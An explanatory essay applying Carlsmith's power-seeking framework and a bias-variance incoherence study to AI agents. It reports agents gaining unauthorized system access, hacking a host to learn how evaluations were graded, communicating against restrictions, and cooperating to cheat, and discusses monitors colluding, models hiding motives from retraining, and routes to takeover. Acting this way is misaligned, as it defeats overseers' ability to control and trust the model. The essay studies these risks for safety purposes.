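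Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models by asking them the same questions many times. They divided each model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The table shows a squared-error version of this measure for three imaginary models answering a four-option question. The correct answer is A.

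| Model | A | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one mistake | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Makes scattered mistakes | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Is almost always right | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the first behaves more like an agent with a wrong goal.

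Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate as the short ones.

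Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With increasing model size, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

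Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. Both could be right, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a better model reduces bias² from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20. Its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but its total error falls from 100 to 30, so it could carry out a long plan more reliably.

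The measure could also miss the behaviour that matters most here. Suppose that in the table's bottom row, A is doing the assigned job and B is a deliberate, well-planned bid to take control. The model does B once in 100 attempts, and the measure counts 99% of its error as incoherence. A bid that rare could still be disastrous if it succeeded.

The models in the study date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a clear right answer that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would dominate in capable models if developers rewarded the wrong thing. For example, if a developer trained an agent to run a company and rewarded it only for profit, the agent might become very consistent at earning money in ways the developer never wanted.

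## How an AI agent's situation differs from a person's or a firm's

Suppose training succeeds in giving an AI agent that runs part of a company the motives of a decent professional. It wants to do the job well, would welcome a little more influence, and dislikes lying and stealing. A human manager with these motives is rarely dangerous, but the manager also has colleagues who would notice a fraud, a career to lose, and limited working hours. An AI agent would work under different conditions, so the same motives might lead it to behave differently.

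### When a grab for power is worth it

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an AI system to choose to take over the world. In 2025, Carlsmith revised the answer to also cover smaller unauthorized power grabs.

To seek power, an AI system has to make plans, carry them out to the end, and consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about some outcome far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with stolen computing power, but it may not have time to steal any. Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet roughly these conditions because companies want systems that can design experiments or run a business, but he sees no strong commercial case for agents that care about the future without limit.

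Seizing power must also be the agent's best option overall, a condition Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have neglected. Whether it is the best option depends on four terms from the first section's inequality: the chance of success (p), how much the agent wants the power (B), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (n), and how bad failure would be (F). Carlsmith adds how satisfied the agent would be if it didn't try. The inequality includes this indirectly, since a satisfied agent has less to gain and more to lose.

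In Carlsmith's example, an employee has an even chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company, but she would then have to flee abroad under a new name. Suppose she values her present life at 60, a rich life on the run at 80, and getting caught at −100, and counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 10. The theft is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−100) − 10 = −20 to her, which is less than 60, so she doesn't steal. She would need a better than 94% chance of success to prefer stealing. If a pay rise increased the value of her present life to 75, she wouldn't steal even if success were certain, because the theft would be worth only 80 − 10 = 70.

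According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, doesn't depend on most of these details because it assumes that takeover would be very easy. If a system is almost certain to succeed, the risk of failure gives it little reason to hold back. If it can take over in many ways, it can probably find one that its scruples don't forbid. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

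Even a small risk of failure can outweigh what a system with modest aims would gain by taking over the world. In Carlsmith's version of Bostrom's paperclip counter, the system's only goal is to make one paperclip. If it is already 99.99% sure that it has made one, taking over the world to check again can add at most 0.01 percentage points. If the attempt carried a 1% chance that people would shut the system down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about a hundred times larger than that gain.

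Carlsmith still finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over very easily, especially if AI improves very fast. The framework is most useful for the period before that, when an agent has some chance of taking over but would still have to weigh the risks.

### The same scruples in a different position

The table applies the first section's inequality to a professional and an AI agent with the same motives. Both value the extra power at B = 100 and count breaking their own norms as a loss of n = 60. The other numbers, also invented, are based on the assumption that the work takes the AI agent less effort and that it has less to lose from failure.

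| Agent | p | c | F | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, poor odds | 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 5 | 270 | holds back |
| Professional, good odds | 0.9 | 20 | 200 | 90 | 100 | holds back |
| AI agent, poor odds | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 80 | holds back |
| AI agent, good odds | 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 63 | acts |

With good odds, the professional narrowly holds back and the AI agent doesn't, although they are equally scrupulous. The AI agent would hold back only if its n were at least 87. If these numbers are roughly right, developers who want AI agents to behave as well as people may have to give them stronger norms than people have, or keep their odds poor.

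Carlsmith thinks ordinary life depends on both kinds of restraint. We make crime difficult and teach children that it's wrong. We don't expect people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone is.

### Copies, speed and lifespan

A developer can run a million copies of a model at once, which makes rare misbehaviour matter more. Suppose a decent professional would commit a serious abuse in one in 100,000 tempting situations. Someone who met ten such situations a year for 40 years would have a 0.4% chance of ever committing such an abuse. A million copies of a model with the same rate of abuse, each meeting one such situation a day, would commit about ten abuses a day.

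Copying also makes a model easier to test. If a model abuses its power in about one of every 100,000 tempting situations, a developer could test it in 300,000 of them and have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one abuse. No employer could test a job applicant that many times. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it does elsewhere, and some models recognize when developers are testing them.

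A company also combines many workers and can outlive its founders, but its owners, managers and staff want different things. Copies of a model are more likely to share aims. Carlsmith notes that they might not, because each copy might want power for itself, like the clones of a selfish person. Overseers could also make it harder for copies to work together by monitoring their communication.

In the earlier example of a corporate scheme, 50 people who each had a 2% chance of reporting it kept the secret 36% of the time. If 50 copies of an AI agent all made the same decision, the scheme would stay secret 98% of the time. Real copies vary from one attempt to the next, so the figure would be somewhere in between. When the copies' shared motives are good, their similarity makes a scheme harder to carry out, because a copy that did go wrong would have trouble finding accomplices.

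Speed mostly gives the agent an advantage over its overseers. If it works 50 times as fast as a person, it does about four years' work between monthly audits. Robert Clive overthrew the government of Bengal before London could have answered a letter about it, and a fast agent could likewise act before its overseers could respond. Other software can check the agent's work at the same speed, but people would then have to trust that software.

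AI agents don't get tired or miss their families, so a long campaign for power would be easier for them to sustain. They also don't age, and an agent that could run indefinitely might wait decades for a better chance of success. But developers often replace their models after a year or so, which leaves a model much less time than a person has. This would cut many long plans short, but a model that cared about the distant future might have a reason to act before it was replaced.

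### Inspection, retraining and shutdown

AI developers can record what an agent writes and does, study its internal workings, retrain it, restore an earlier version, and switch it off. Employers can't read their employees' thoughts or return them to an earlier state. These controls make an agent that seeks power less likely to succeed, as long as developers use them and the agent can't get around them.

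Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three such incidents. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

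No company could examine an employee's working life as thoroughly as a developer can examine an AI agent's records. But the fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it only after July because the first search missed some records. So even when developers have the evidence, they can find it too late to prevent harm.

The incidents also involved a mistake about what was real, which a human professional would seldom make. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to real people, so good norms aren't enough if it misunderstands where it is. But an agent that suspects that every tempting opportunity might be a test has a reason to behave well even when it isn't being tested.

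Shutdown may deter an AI agent much less than prison deters a person. If an agent cares only about some result in the world, and thousands of copies would keep working towards it, shutting down one copy hardly affects that result. Shutdown would matter more to an agent that cared about finishing its own project.

Retraining has no close human equivalent. An employer can dismiss a manager but can't make the manager want something else. Retraining lets developers correct bad motives they discover, but it also gives an agent with those motives a reason to hide them. Carlsmith describes the possibility of a system manipulating its own training to preserve its values. A decent agent would have less reason to resist retraining, although it might if it thought the new values were wrong.

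### Property, office and permission

Presidents can command soldiers because they hold an office, and founders can sell shares because they legally own them. AI agents hold no office and own no property. Katja Grace has argued that an AI system's power may depend on how much power people grant it. For example, an agent may be very good at business and still need a person to sign the contract.

This makes it harder for the agent to seize power, but it also removes some of the restraints that a professional faces. A manager who wants more influence can seek promotion or start a company, and risks losing a house and a pension by cheating. An AI agent with no lawful way to get what it wants, and nothing of its own to lose, has less reason to follow the rules. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts would give them lawful options and something to lose,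 but it would also give them more power initially.

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued that lawful trade could be better than conquest even for an AI system that didn't share human values. The commenter reasoned that a system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them, while a war would be wasteful and might destroy the system. The commenter also pointed out that almost nobody else fully shares the commenter's values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently taken away the commenter's power.

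Another reader answered that Carlsmith's premise of very easy takeover already covers these costs. The commenter disagreed, because something can be easy and still not worth doing. As takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink, so a system might calculate that takeover would leave it slightly worse off.

This defence depends on the system placing some value on the peaceful option. One reader expected it to place almost none, because its values would barely overlap with ours, and thought such a system would choose plans that looked harmless but gradually shifted the balance of power in its favour. Another worried that AI systems could gain control without violence, through persuasion or lobbying. The commenter conceded that the argument about war didn't cover a future in which people voluntarily handed over control.

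AI agents have also taken access that nobody meant to give them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Grace's point therefore seems stronger for public office or a bank account than for access to computers, where an agent may be able to take what it needs.

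Kapoor and Narayanan consider this mainly a security failure that known precautions would have prevented. They note that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a similar complaint from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the systems they use internally.

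### A good record with little opportunity

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses how much danger the company's own models posed as of July. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and very unlikely to have hidden, severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developers intend) that affects everything they do. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It also expects its safeguards to limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

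Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring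 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

If METR is right, these models are much like a bank clerk who has never had the keys to the vault. The clerk may be honest, but the money still being there is little evidence of that. In the first section's terms, p is low, which protects people only until p rises.

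In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. A popular model can deal with more people in a few weeks than a professional meets in a lifetime, but most of those interactions are ordinary requests, which offer few chances to gain much power.

Limits on capability may not protect people for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are quickly getting better at abilities useful for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning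 threshold for automated research.

A capable agent that often makes mistakes would still struggle to carry out a long, secret plan. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He doesn't expect the gap to last. Companies have a strong incentive to close it, because customers want reliable agents.

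Developers would then need better evidence about motives. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An employer would have the same trouble with an applicant who had seen the interview questions beforehand.

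### Whether AI agents would check each other

People restrain each other partly because a person who grabs power usually threatens somebody else's plans. The commenter who defended lawful trade expected AI agents to restrain each other for the same reason. If one agent wanted to rule the world, every other agent whose goals it threatened would oppose it, including agents that didn't care about people. The commenter saw no strong reason for all AI systems to unite against humanity, and thought a future war would more likely have humans and AI systems on both sides.

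Carlsmith also thinks other AI systems could help a lot. The first superintelligent agent would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker ones, and its developer could have used them to improve security and look for flaws in the agent's supervision. Rival companies would have powerful systems too. It isn't clear how much of an advantage the smartest agent would have over many fast agents that were only somewhat less intelligent.

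But an agent that is supposed to watch another could help it instead. Carlsmith gives the example of a monitor that recognizes a dangerous action and approves it anyway. The two agents might not need to communicate if each could predict what the other would do. They might share aims, or make a deal that serves their different aims.

Such checks work less well when the agents are similar. Suppose each of three monitors has a 10% chance of siding with a misbehaving agent. If they decide independently, all three side with it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all three side with it 10% of the time, and the extra two add no protection. Carlsmith expects agents to be less alike when they come from companies with different training methods, though similarities between those methods could still give the agents similar faults.

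The incidents of summer 2026 show that agents can cooperate against the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan report that some OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki although the developers had restricted this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe large groups of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources. The agents debated, put pressure on one another and chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. These incidents are evidence against relying on agents to report each other, at least when they come from the same developer and work on the same kind of task. They are weaker evidence about agents from rival companies with conflicting instructions.

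AI agents could leave people without protection even if they never cooperated with each other. If one company's agent escaped human control and people asked another company's agent to stop it, the second agent might also pursue its own aims. Carlsmith therefore thinks it will be much harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of AI systems as a group than on that of a single system.

A balance of power among AI agents would also not necessarily benefit people. The English and French East India Companies fought each other in India in the 1740s and 1750s, but their rivalry did not prevent the conquest of Bengal. People would benefit more if some of the agents, or those directing them, were on their side and strong enough to affect the outcome.

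Carlsmith suggests that some of the checking could come from AI systems that don't pursue distant goals. Deciding whether a proposed action looks dangerous, or whether a program contains a hidden flaw, doesn't require long-term planning. A system whose goals concerned only the case in front of it would have little use for a share of the power. People could also rely partly on simpler tools whose workings they can verify, though he still expects restraining a superintelligent agent to take a great deal of work by other very capable AI systems.
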